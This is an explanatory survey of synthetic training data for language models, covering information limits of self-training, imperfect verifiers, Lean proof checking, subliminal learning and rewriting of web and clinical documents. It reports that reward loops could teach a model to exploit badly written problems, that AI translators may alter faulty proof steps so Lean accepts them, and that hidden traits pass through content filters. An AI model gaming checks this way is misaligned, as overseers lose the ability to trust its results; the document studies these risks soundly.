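Let X be the facts or rules that make answers to the task correct, and let Zₜ be the model in generation t. The mutual information I(X; Zₜ) measures, in bits, how much the model reveals about X. In a closed loop, the next model learns only from data that Zₜ generated, so everything it knows about the task has passed through Zₜ. It follows that

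I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ).

For example, suppose a company's refund period is either 14 or 30 days, and both are equally likely at first. Knowing the right period takes 1 bit of information. A model with a 90% chance of having learned the right period has 0.53 bits. If its successor misreads the generated data 5% of the time, the successor's chance of being right falls to 86% and its information to 0.42 bits. Generating more examples may prevent the misreading, but the successor still can't have more than 0.53 bits, because every example repeats the first model's answer.

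The limit is higher if the loop includes an outside signal S, such as fresh human data, the results of running a program, or a fixed set of rules for judging answers:

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ).

The last term is the information that S provides about the task beyond what the model already has. Looking up the company's refund policy would provide the missing 0.47 bits, while asking a second model that always makes the same mistakes as the first would provide none. The formula gives only a maximum, since a student may fail to learn from an informative signal.

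This also helps explain why accumulating data works. Each new model can still learn from the original data, so it can recover what the previous model lost. But without fresh data or another signal, no later model can contain more information about the task than the original data did.

Randomness gives a model trained on its own output different attempts to choose from, but the model needs an outside signal to learn which attempts are right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gets this signal from a program that checks the answers.

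### A judge that rejected nearly everything

Li and colleagues stress that the outside signal must not change along with the model. They give an example from their unfinished work on a judge that decides whether responses meet requirements such as being concise or following a requested format. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, with no correct list to compare against. The researchers then trained it repeatedly on its own previous judgements.

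The judge accepted fewer responses after every round, until it rejected nearly all of them. The responses were the same each time, so only the judge's standards had changed. Its criticisms looked reasonable in any single round, so the drift would have been hard to notice from inside the loop.

Li and colleagues go too far in calling this exactly what the inequality predicts. The inequality implies that the judge couldn't become better informed about the real requirements, but it doesn't determine whether the judge would become stricter, become more lenient or stay the same. They also give no figures for the acceptance rate, so the example is useful mainly as a warning. A developer who lets a model update its own judge should regularly test the judge on a fixed set of responses that people have already assessed.

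### What a model can gain from computation alone

The data processing inequality does not account for the computation needed to process data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the inequality therefore gives a misleading picture of what real models can learn from synthetic data.

Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without studying any human games. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so in the usual mathematical sense, playing millions of games adds no information to the rules. Yet AlphaZero became better than any human player. The rules fit on a few pages and can't account for everything the program learned, even if one counts them as an outside signal because they decide who wins.

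Someone with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from the rules of the game, but no real learner can. Similarly, the rules of multiplication determine every product, but a list of worked examples still helps a student who can't do long multiplication in the time available.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They look for the shortest description of the data that the learner can use within that limit. The description has two parts, a model of the patterns and a record of the details that the model can't predict. Epiplexity is the amount of information in the model.

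A rough estimate is the area between a student's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss starts 3 bits per token above its final level and falls steadily to that level over a million tokens, the area is 1.5 million bits. The area is small for random passwords, because the loss barely falls, and for one endlessly repeated sentence, because the loss falls almost at once. It is larger for data with many patterns that take a long time to learn.

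This reply supports some training on a model's own output. A model could spend an hour on a difficult calculation and then train its successor on the result, so that the successor can use the method immediately. The successor benefits even though the answer followed from information the first model already had. But if nothing checks the calculation, the successor will also learn any mistakes in it. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure will help with a particular task.

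Computation still can't supply arbitrary facts, so the support desk would also need real observations. A model that understands lithium batteries could work out that some will overheat and that customers will report smoke, even if its training data contained no such report, but it would need real data to learn that critical requests make up 5% of the total.

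## Can checking the output make it correct?

A verifier is anything outside the generator that accepts or rejects its output, such as a proof checker, a set of tests or a person. It can supply information that a model can't get by training on its own output. How much it helps depends mainly on how often it accepts wrong answers and how often the generator is right.

### Generate, check and retrain

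Most systems that train on verified output repeat four steps:

1. The generator writes several candidate answers to each problem.
2. The verifier accepts or rejects each candidate.
3. The developer trains the model on the accepted candidates.
4. The new model becomes the generator.

Researchers call the first two steps rejection sampling. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the generator gives answer y to problem x, and let a(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. As Li and colleagues set out, the accepted answers then follow the distribution

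π_accepted(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) × a(x, y).

The verifier can only select from what the generator writes, so it can't add a right answer to the dataset if the generator never writes one. If the generator writes the right answer 5% of the time, the developer needs 45 attempts for a 90% chance of getting it at least once.

OpenAI used this loop in an early theorem prover, described in *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022). A language model learned to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each new proof became training data, which allowed the model to solve harder and harder problems. It solved various problems from American school competitions and two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

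### What an imperfect checker does to a dataset

Suppose a checker accepts 98% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The generator is right on 60% of its easy attempts and 5% of its hard ones, and the developer collects 1,000 attempts at each kind of problem.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers written | 600 | 50 |
| Right answers kept | 588 | 49 |
| Wrong answers kept | 40 | 95 |
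| Share of kept answers that are right | 94% | 34% |

Checking raises the accuracy of the whole set from 33% to 83%. But about two thirds of the kept answers to hard problems are wrong, and hard problems are where the model most needs good examples. Hard problems also make up only 19% of the kept answers, down from half of the attempts.

The checker accepts 98% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so the odds that an accepted answer is right are 9.8 times the odds before checking. For easy problems, the odds rise from 3:2 to about 15:1. For hard problems, they rise from 1:19 to only about 1:2. Accepting every right answer would raise the share of accepted answers that are right on hard problems only from 34.0% to 34.5%. To raise that share to 94%, the checker would have to accept only about one wrong answer in 285.

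A perfect checker would distort the proportions even more. It would keep 600 answers to easy problems and 50 to hard ones, so hard problems would make up only 8% of the set. The developer could correct this by making 12 times as many attempts at the hard problems, which would take more computing time but add no errors. With the imperfect checker, 4.4 times as many attempts at the hard problems would make the numbers equal, but the accuracy of the whole set would fall from 83% to 64%, so the developer would have to choose between an accurate dataset and a representative one.

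A second checker with the same error rates would raise accuracy on the hard problems to 83% if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. If both checkers accepted the same wrong answers, the second would barely raise accuracy.

### Which verifiers are most reliable?

Wrong answers that pass verification do the most damage, so it makes sense to rank verifiers by how rarely they accept one. Proof checkers rank first and program tests second. Judge models, people and agreement among samples usually rank lower, but their order depends on the task.

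A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions, so it is nearly as reliable on hard problems as on easy ones. But the checker is itself a program and can have bugs. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean, a proof checker, has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false proof through. Large proofs can also be hard to check. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blog's author ran out of memory trying to check it and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

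Tests show only that a program works on the inputs tested. Suppose a generator writes a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. It would pass a test on 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2025, but it is wrong about 1900 and 2100. Random tests can miss such errors too. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 61% chance of passing 50 random tests.

A developer can check answers by asking the generator the same question many times and keeping the most common answer. This works well if the wrong answers are scattered, but not if one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the generator gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, taking more samples makes the developer more likely to keep the wrong one.

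Judge models can assess qualities that no simple program can test, such as whether a support reply is polite and answers the customer's question. But a judge that learned from similar text may share the generator's mistakes. It also has to stay fixed as the model changes, or its standards may drift. Li and colleagues cite, as an example of a fixed judge, a system at Anthropic in which one agent does the work and a separate one evaluates it. Separating the roles produced large gains over having the same model do both, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the evaluator fixed.

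Human reviewers vary too much to have a fixed place in the ranking. An expert with a week to study a proof may find an error that any judge model would miss, while a rater with 30 seconds per answer may accept anything that sounds confident. After an internal model attempted ten research-level problems, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Few developers could afford to pay experts to review thousands of examples.

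### What happens after many rounds?

Over repeated rounds of training, accuracy depends on whether the checker's mistakes are random or consistent. Suppose each new model becomes exactly as accurate as the data it trains on. If the checker accepts a random 10% of wrong answers in every round, accuracy on hard problems rises from 5% to 34% after one round, 83% after two, and 98% after three. But if the checker always accepts the same kinds of wrong answer, then after the first round the model makes only those mistakes. The checker then accepts nearly everything the model writes, so accuracy stays at about 34%.

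Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed a more general version of this problem for linear regression. The model has to learn a set of numbers θ* that relates inputs x to outputs y, apart from random noise. The researchers represent the verifier's knowledge as a ball with centre θ_c and radius r. The true values lie somewhere inside the ball, but not necessarily at its centre. The verifier accepts an example if

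|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and σ_c allows for noise. A smaller radius makes the verifier stricter, and the distance from θ_c to θ* is its bias.

For example, suppose a company wants to model how long its deliveries take. The true average is 5 days, with a standard deviation of 1 day, but a few unusually slow deliveries have led the company to estimate an average of 7. The verifier accepts any time between 4 and 7 days, a range centred on 5.5. It rejects about half of the times the model generates because they are longer than 7 days, and the average of the rest is 6.2. If the company retrains the model on the accepted times and repeats the process, the accepted average falls to 5.9, then 5.7. The estimate keeps approaching 5.5, so the error shrinks from 2 days towards half a day, but no further.

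A model that started with a better estimate could end up with a worse one. The first round would move an estimate of 4.8 days to 5.1, which is closer to the true value of 5, but later rounds would move it away again, towards 5.5.

Yi and colleagues explain the early gains as a trade-off between bias and variance. They divide the expected squared error after one round into three parts:

error = synthetic variance + verification variance + (verification bias)².

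Synthetic variance comes from the randomness of the generated examples, and it shrinks as their number grows. Verification variance comes from which real examples happened to be in the original sample. Filtering reduces it by moving estimates that were too high or too low towards the verifier's centre. But if that centre is wrong, filtering also adds bias. Filtering improves the model as long as it reduces variance by more than the bias it adds.

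Over many rounds, the original data matters less and less. Yi and colleagues prove that, for a suitable retraining procedure, the expected squared distance between the model and the verifier's centre after k rounds is at most

ρ²ᵏ × (initial expected squared distance) + (a term for sampling noise),

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.8, for instance, ten rounds reduce the first term by about 99%. The noise term disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster but doesn't change where it ends up. In a simulation with a biased verifier, the model settled at the verifier's centre over 60 rounds and not at the true values.

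The researchers then tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on only 500 of them. In each of 40 rounds, the generator produced new images, a second network estimated how likely each one was to be real, and the researchers retrained the generator on the best 10%. They selected the best 10% separately for each digit, because otherwise the easiest digits to generate would have dominated the data.

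The best generator reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 21.17, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, quality fell sharply. But the strongest verifier was trained on all 60,000 images, so the experiment shows that a verifier can pass on some of what it learned from a large real dataset, not that 500 real images are enough. Verifiers trained on fewer real images helped less, and the weakest led to an early plateau or a decline.

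A test with a language model had a similar limitation, because its verifier needed summaries written by people. SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, summarized news articles, and the verifier selected the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Researchers retrained the model on this selection, and its scores rose for several rounds before levelling off, while a model retrained without filtering made no lasting progress. A developer without human summaries couldn't use this method.

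The theory is also of little help in predicting variety, because it measures a model's quality by a single distance from the truth. In the delivery example, about 18% of real deliveries take less than 4 days or more than 7, and the verifier would reject all of them. A generator that learned the full range of accepted times would stop producing times outside it, even if its average were perfect. The MNIST experiment had the same problem. Yi and colleagues attribute its final plateau partly to the verifier disproportionately rejecting the kinds of image that were harder to generate.

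### Mathematics with a proof checker

Generating and checking works best in mathematics, because a proof checker accepts almost no false proofs. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription.

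*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, which are often easier to check than general proofs. Among the general results, the paper reports that the model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

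According to Xena, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on a construction from it. By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 other papers, which Leech and colleagues describe as normal for research at this level.

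A proof checker catches sign errors, which a human reader can easily miss. These errors can also spread through generated data when some examples build on others. If a developer had generated a hundred more papers from the faulty one, its single wrong sign could have invalidated all of them.

The release also shows that even an excellent verifier can't supply solutions the model didn't find. The 372 solved problems are about 9% of those the model received. A training set built from the results would omit the other 3,600 or so, which are probably harder on average. A successor trained on the successes might solve some of them, as happened with OpenAI's theorem prover in 2022, but it wouldn't necessarily solve them all.

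### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't confirm that the statement means what the developer intended. Xena gives a simple example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is to make a, b and c "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. The resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

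A mistake that makes a statement false would do little harm, since Lean would reject any attempted proof of it. Mistakes that make a statement true but too easy are more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, the statement would be true because no such number exists, and Lean would accept a very short proof. A training loop that rewards accepted proofs could then teach the model to look for badly written problems.

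An expert can usually spot such errors in a short statement. The Lean statement of the result about the zeta function has nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematics library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for manipulation. Other statements are much harder to inspect. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the theorem. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved from them, since a mistake would probably have made the theorem false.

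Sometimes the statement is right but covers less than the accompanying text. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said the code covered every main result. But if a developer labelled a paper "verified" whenever its code passed the checker, the label would be misleading for about 13% of these theorems.

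Even when the formal theorem matches the written one, the formal proof may not match the written proof. *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found this mismatch between the Lean proof and the written proof in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean may change or replace a faulty step to get the code accepted. The theorem is then proved, but the written argument may still contain the fault. This matters for synthetic data because a developer may want to train a model on the written argument to teach it to explain mathematics in English.

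Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can translate all possible texts perfectly. The proof doesn't establish how often a good translator makes mistakes on ordinary papers, which a developer would need to know.

### Traits that pass through a content filter

Checking the content of every example may not be enough even if the checker makes no mistakes. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up traits from data that appears unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and repeats it with open models.

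The researchers instruct a generator to love a particular animal, such as cats. They then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers, and a filter discards every reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats. When asked questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", the student in some cases names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

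One explanation is that a model's internal representations of different words and numbers overlap, so making one more likely also makes others more likely. A love of cats slightly changes the numbers the generator chooses. When the student learns to choose the same numbers, it may also become more likely to say "cat". Consistent with this, other researchers found that the effect disappears if training ignores the positions where the generator and the student would predict different tokens.

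The effect depends heavily on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The size of the addition depends on a number called the rank. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose generator loved wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves changed with the rank as follows:

| Rank | Answers mentioning wolves |
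|---|---|
| Before training | 8.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it didn't appear at any rank for dolphins. It also disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found that the effect depends on the generator and the student sharing the same base model, so using a generator from a different family is one way to reduce the risk.

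Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA, and their results support this for the small open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies.

How often the trait appears also depends on the prompt. When both training and testing used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, 97.9% of the student's answers at rank 8 mentioned wolves. When the same student was tested without a system prompt, 13.0% of its answers mentioned them, and with Qwen's usual system prompt, 0.9% did. A developer looking for such a trait should therefore test the student with the prompt from its training data as well as with others, because the trait may rarely appear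 without that prompt.

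## Does rewriting real documents keep the data true and varied?

A verifier can catch a wrong refund period only if it has the company's refund policy to compare with. A developer who has the policy could instead give it to the generator at the start. In this approach, which researchers call grounding, the generator turns a real document into another form, such as a summary, a tutorial, a table or a set of questions and answers. The facts and the topic come from the document, so the generator needs to guess less, and a varied collection of documents should lead to varied topics even if the generator tends to repeat itself.

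### From textbooks to rewritten web pages

The first large synthetic pretraining sets relied mostly on what the generating model had learned in training. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on textbook-style lessons written by larger models, and the Phi models outperformed some models ten times their size. Cosmopedia, a similar open dataset, contains over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that the model Mixtral 8x7B wrote on a predefined set of topics. But Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, points out that nobody can list everything a model should learn.

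WRAP, a method from 2024, started from web pages instead of a list of topics. A fairly small model rephrased the pages in several styles, such as questions and answers, which made training about three times as fast. NVIDIA applied the idea on a larger scale in Nemotron-CC, a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic.

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) describes a later version called BeyondWeb. Models with 8 billion parameters averaged 63.7% on 14 tests after training on BeyondWeb, compared with 61.1% for the best synthetic part of Nemotron-CC and 56.6% for RedPajama, a collection of lightly filtered web text. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in this result. It also selected high-quality pages to rewrite, so part of the lead over RedPajama may come from the selection rather than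 the rewriting.

In another experiment, the company trained small models on equal amounts of web text and synthetic text. Models trained with summaries of the same web pages, written in response to a one-line instruction, averaged 46.7%. The average was 47.1% with Cosmopedia and 45.5% when the web pages were repeated instead. Much of Cosmopedia's benefit may therefore come from packing information more densely, which doesn't require the generator to know the subject.

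### Which formats help most?

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared rewriting formats under equal conditions. They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter student model on 21 billion tokens. Half of the tokens were original pages from FineWeb-HQ, a set of web pages that a classifier had rated as highly educational, and half were rewrites of such pages by Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. Each student's score is its average over 12 benchmarks in six categories, from 0 to 100. The main baseline is DCLM, a carefully filtered web collection.

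| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.31 |
| Table with a question about it | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| List of frequently asked questions (FAQ) | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 14.30 |
| **DCLM, not rewritten** | **13.77** |
| Continuation of the page | 13.73 |
| Improved draft, after planning | 13.72 |
| Condensed version | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrase | 13.14 |
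| List of facts | 13.11 |
| Summary | 13.01 |
| **FineWeb-HQ, not rewritten** | **11.82** |
| Textbook-style passage | 11.81 |

Only formats that add questions or a teaching structure beat DCLM, but every format except the textbook-style passage beat FineWeb-HQ, the dataset the generator was rewriting. These paraphrases would therefore gain more than a point for a developer who has only FineWeb-HQ, but nothing for one who already has DCLM. Small differences in the table mean little, since scores in a separate set of repeated runs had standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.49 points.

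Question formats may do better partly because they resemble the tests. With a better generator, the table format scored 18.7 points above DCLM on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, but lower than DCLM on HellaSwag (7.66 compared with 9.25), in which a model picks the likely continuation of an everyday scene. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with a closer match to a benchmark's format, and their averages can't separate the two.

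### Does the mixture still need real text?

The students did worse without original web pages, although the difference was tiny for word problems:

| Format | Synthetic text only | Half real text |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQ | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

In the detailed scores from Niklaus and colleagues, most of the improvement from FAQs and tutorials is in reading comprehension, and most of the improvement from tables is in answering questions about tables. Three tests of everyday language understanding, including HellaSwag, account for only about a tenth of the improvement for these formats, although Niklaus and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to those tests. Real text therefore seems to help more broadly than they suggest.

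A little real text may be enough. With SmolLM2 1.7B as the generator, the average score of the four formats rose from 15.1 with 10% synthetic text to 16.8 with 60%, then stayed almost level up to 90%. FineWeb-HQ alone scores 11.8, so going from no synthetic text to 10% produced about two thirds of the total gain. The best proportion varies, though. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, which covers more than 1,000 models, found large benefits from a mixture with only about one third rephrased text.

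The quality of the real text mixed with the rewrites matters too. Tutorials made from FineWeb-HQ scored 14.32 when mixed with DCLM but 13.61 when mixed with low-quality web pages. Rewriting can also use pages that a developer would otherwise discard. Tutorials based on low-quality pages, mixed with FineWeb-HQ, scored 12.99, better than FineWeb-HQ alone. Rewriting such pages could improve coverage as well as scores, since Yandex found that filters remove some useful facts along with the bad writing.

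These benchmarks don't show whether rewritten text helps a student learn the distribution of real text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured this by the loss on unseen, unaltered web pages. They started with only 200 million tokens of web text. The best model they could train on it, with 300 million parameters, had a loss of 3.55. They then had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite every page as a Wikipedia article up to 32 times. Training on the rewrites mixed with the originals lowered the loss to 3.41, about what they would expect from 1.48 times as much real text.

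The benefit levelled off at around 32 rewrites per page. Joining a page and all its rewrites into one long document raised the benefit from the equivalent of 1.48 times as much real text to 1.64 times. Some of these gains may come from knowledge Llama acquired from its own, much larger training set, although Kim and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation. Either way, the rewrites moved the student model closer to real web text, even though they were all in a different style.

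### A training corpus made from Wikipedia

The company Pleias went further and removed web pages from training. Its SYNTH corpus, described in *It's All Training*, contains almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages. That is about a thousand times as many as the source passages, which contain about 80 million.

Pleias first used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write training examples for two smaller models. One model writes a question about a passage. The other receives the question, the passage and a closely related one from elsewhere in the collection, and writes its reasoning and an answer. Other parts of the corpus teach skills such as arithmetic, editing and creative writing.

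A large model produced a narrow range of questions even when given varied instructions, so Pleias used a program to choose each question's properties at random. These include its type, difficulty and language, and whether the user is an expert, a professional or an informal reader. The program also sets the share of refusals, corrections and hedges by requesting a negative result 10% of the time, an absurd question 5% of the time and an ambiguous question another 5%.

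To test factual accuracy, the researchers asked models what they knew about 500 subjects from the source articles. Another model split each response into separate statements and compared them with Wikipedia. Precision is

supported statements / (supported statements + contradicted statements).

The SYNTH model with 600 million parameters reached 79.3%, compared with 65.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, which is about the same size and was trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. The largest SYNTH model, with 13 billion parameters, reached 81.7%, slightly less than two comparable web-trained models (82.6% and 82.9%), although the paper says that SYNTH models lead in every size group. The largest SYNTH model had a higher share of supported statements than those two when unverifiable statements were included in the total.

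All 500 of these subjects come from the SYNTH models' training material, which gives those models an advantage, so the researchers also tested 600 subjects from other Wikipedia articles. The largest SYNTH model declined to answer about 67% of them, and its precision on the rest was 62%. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters for each token, declined only 7% and had a precision of 81%. It gave 10,581 supported statements, compared with 960 from the SYNTH model. Declining to answer prevents many errors, but it can't make up for the much wider range of subjects on the web.

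### Why do two papers disagree about SYNTH?

In Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, SYNTH scored 10.03, below DCLM and FineWeb-HQ and above only the low-quality web pages, which scored 8.83. But in *It's All Training*, a model trained on SYNTH beat otherwise identical models trained on other text by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended questions.

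The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Niklaus and colleagues | *It's All Training* |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Filtered web pages | Wikipedia, educational PDFs |
| Student's parameters | 1.2 billion | 600 million |
| Training tokens | 21 billion | About 158 billion |
| Test format | Text completion after three examples | Chat, without examples |

*It's All Training* compares SYNTH with English Wikipedia and a collection of educational PDF documents, not with ordinary web pages. The student model trained on Wikipedia for about 17 passes, far beyond the point at which repetition usually stops helping much. The paper therefore doesn't show that SYNTH would beat a web collection such as DCLM.

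The shorter training in the other study may have put SYNTH at a disadvantage. Training on 21 billion tokens covers only about a quarter of the corpus, while the student in *It's All Training* was trained on all of it about twice. Niklaus and colleagues also don't say clearly whether they mixed web text with SYNTH, and their own formats scored up to two points lower without web text.

The test formats probably matter most. SYNTH teaches a model to reason and answer in a chat, so models trained on it aren't used to completing text after three examples. The chat tests in *It's All Training* favor those models instead. The other models couldn't give valid multiple-choice answers until Pleias briefly trained them on conversations and sample questions. Even then, they scored 26.1% and 25.1%, about what guessing would give. They may lack the knowledge, or they may not have learned to choose a letter.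 The lead on open-ended questions is better evidence because those questions don't require choosing a letter.

Format explains only part of SYNTH's poor score in the other study. SYNTH scored 6.07 on the trivia test, compared with 13.76 for DCLM, and 4.71 on HellaSwag, compared with 9.25. An encyclopedia covers few everyday scenes, and 58,698 articles leave out many facts, so these weaknesses are consistent with what SYNTH's developers found on new subjects.

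Both results can be correct, because SYNTH may efficiently teach a small model to answer questions about selected subjects and still be worse than good web text for general knowledge. To settle the matter, someone would have to train identical models on SYNTH and DCLM for about 150 billion tokens and test them in both formats. The comparison should also include the compute used to generate the data. With a share of that compute included, the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model took 2,379 hours of GPU time, while each of the models it beat took about 1,000.

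### What do rewrites leave out or invent?

Even with the right document, a model may rewrite it unfaithfully. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rephrase 4.6 million hospital notes. For two of the models, they split a sample of the notes into individual facts and had Gemini 2.5 check them. Precision is the share of facts in the rewrite that the original supports, and recall is the share of the original's facts that the rewrite keeps.

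| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all notes | 90% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, long notes | 90% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, in short pieces | 87% | 79% |
| Mistral, all notes | 97% | 81% |
| Mistral, long notes | 96% | 72% |
| Mistral, in short pieces | 94% | 78% |

Omissions were much more common than false statements. Rewriting long notes in pieces of about 150 words preserved more facts but produced more errors, because the model processed each piece without the rest of the note. Some rewrites mixed up blood pressure and breathing rate, and others contained made-up names and dates in place of those removed for privacy.

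The missing details hardly affected predictions of whether a patient would die in hospital, but they lowered scores for assigning detailed diagnosis codes by 4–10%. A developer who tested only the simpler predictions would have missed the problem. But adding rewritten notes to real ones helped models learn rare diagnosis codes, so incomplete rewrites can still be useful when the originals stay in the training set.

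Generators also fill gaps in a document with details that such documents usually contain. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote patients' own accounts as clinical descriptions. For two of the three styles of account, 34% of the rewrites gave an age that the patient hadn't mentioned, and it was typically wrong by 8 years. Rewrites often added stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies". About 12% of the invented values matched the textbook case behind the account, so the models sometimes relied on memory even when they had a document to work from.

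A rewrite can also change the relationship between facts. In a sample published by Niklaus and colleagues, one rewrite of a web page about the architect Paul Revere Williams lists the comedian Ellen DeGeneres among his clients. Another rewrite of the same page says that Williams died in 1980. DeGeneres was in her early twenties then, so she probably owned one of his houses later rather than hiring him.

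Developers can train a generator to stay closer to its source. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, used reinforcement learning with a reward for faithful paraphrases, building on their earlier method, *RePro* (2025). The reward is

[similarity ≥ 0.65] × [same structure] × [length ≤ 1.25 × original length],

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Other rewards favour good writing and material that the student hasn't yet learned. The resulting data was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much unique real text as repeating the originals was. But these conditions are better at detecting a change of subject than a small factual error. If a rewrite changed a refund period from 30 days to 14, its similarity, structure and length would hardly change.

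Errors in rewrites don't always outweigh the benefits. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that adding rewritten pages to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model raised its score on a group of knowledge tests from 51.3% to 54.3%. It also improved results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Niklaus and colleagues found that only 57% of the equations in SmolLM2's word problems were correct, compared with 79% for Qwen 3, yet models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites performed better. These tests measure general ability, so they wouldn't reveal whether a model had learned the wrong dose from a particular patient's record.

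### Do varied sources lead to varied rewrites?

Varied documents ensure varied topics, but the generator can still repeat the same phrasing. When Niklaus and colleagues had each generator write 10,000 math word problems, 7,619 of Qwen 3's outputs began with the same ten characters. Qwen 3 used 40 different openings, while SmolLM2 used 1,897.

The researchers think this variety explains SmolLM2's success despite its bad arithmetic. Their other results make the explanation less convincing. Gemma 3 had almost as many openings as SmolLM2 (1,857), but its average score over the four formats was only 14.72, compared with 16.55 for SmolLM2. Falcon 3 had just 476 openings and came second, with 15.54. SmolLM2's training had also included rewriting, which may have helped more than the variety of its openings.

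Rewriting documents in several formats can limit repetition. Tramel cites an experiment by the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, in which training once on each of ten different rewrites was at least as useful as training ten times on one rewrite. However, adding formats can't supply facts missing from the source.

### How much synthetic text do models use?

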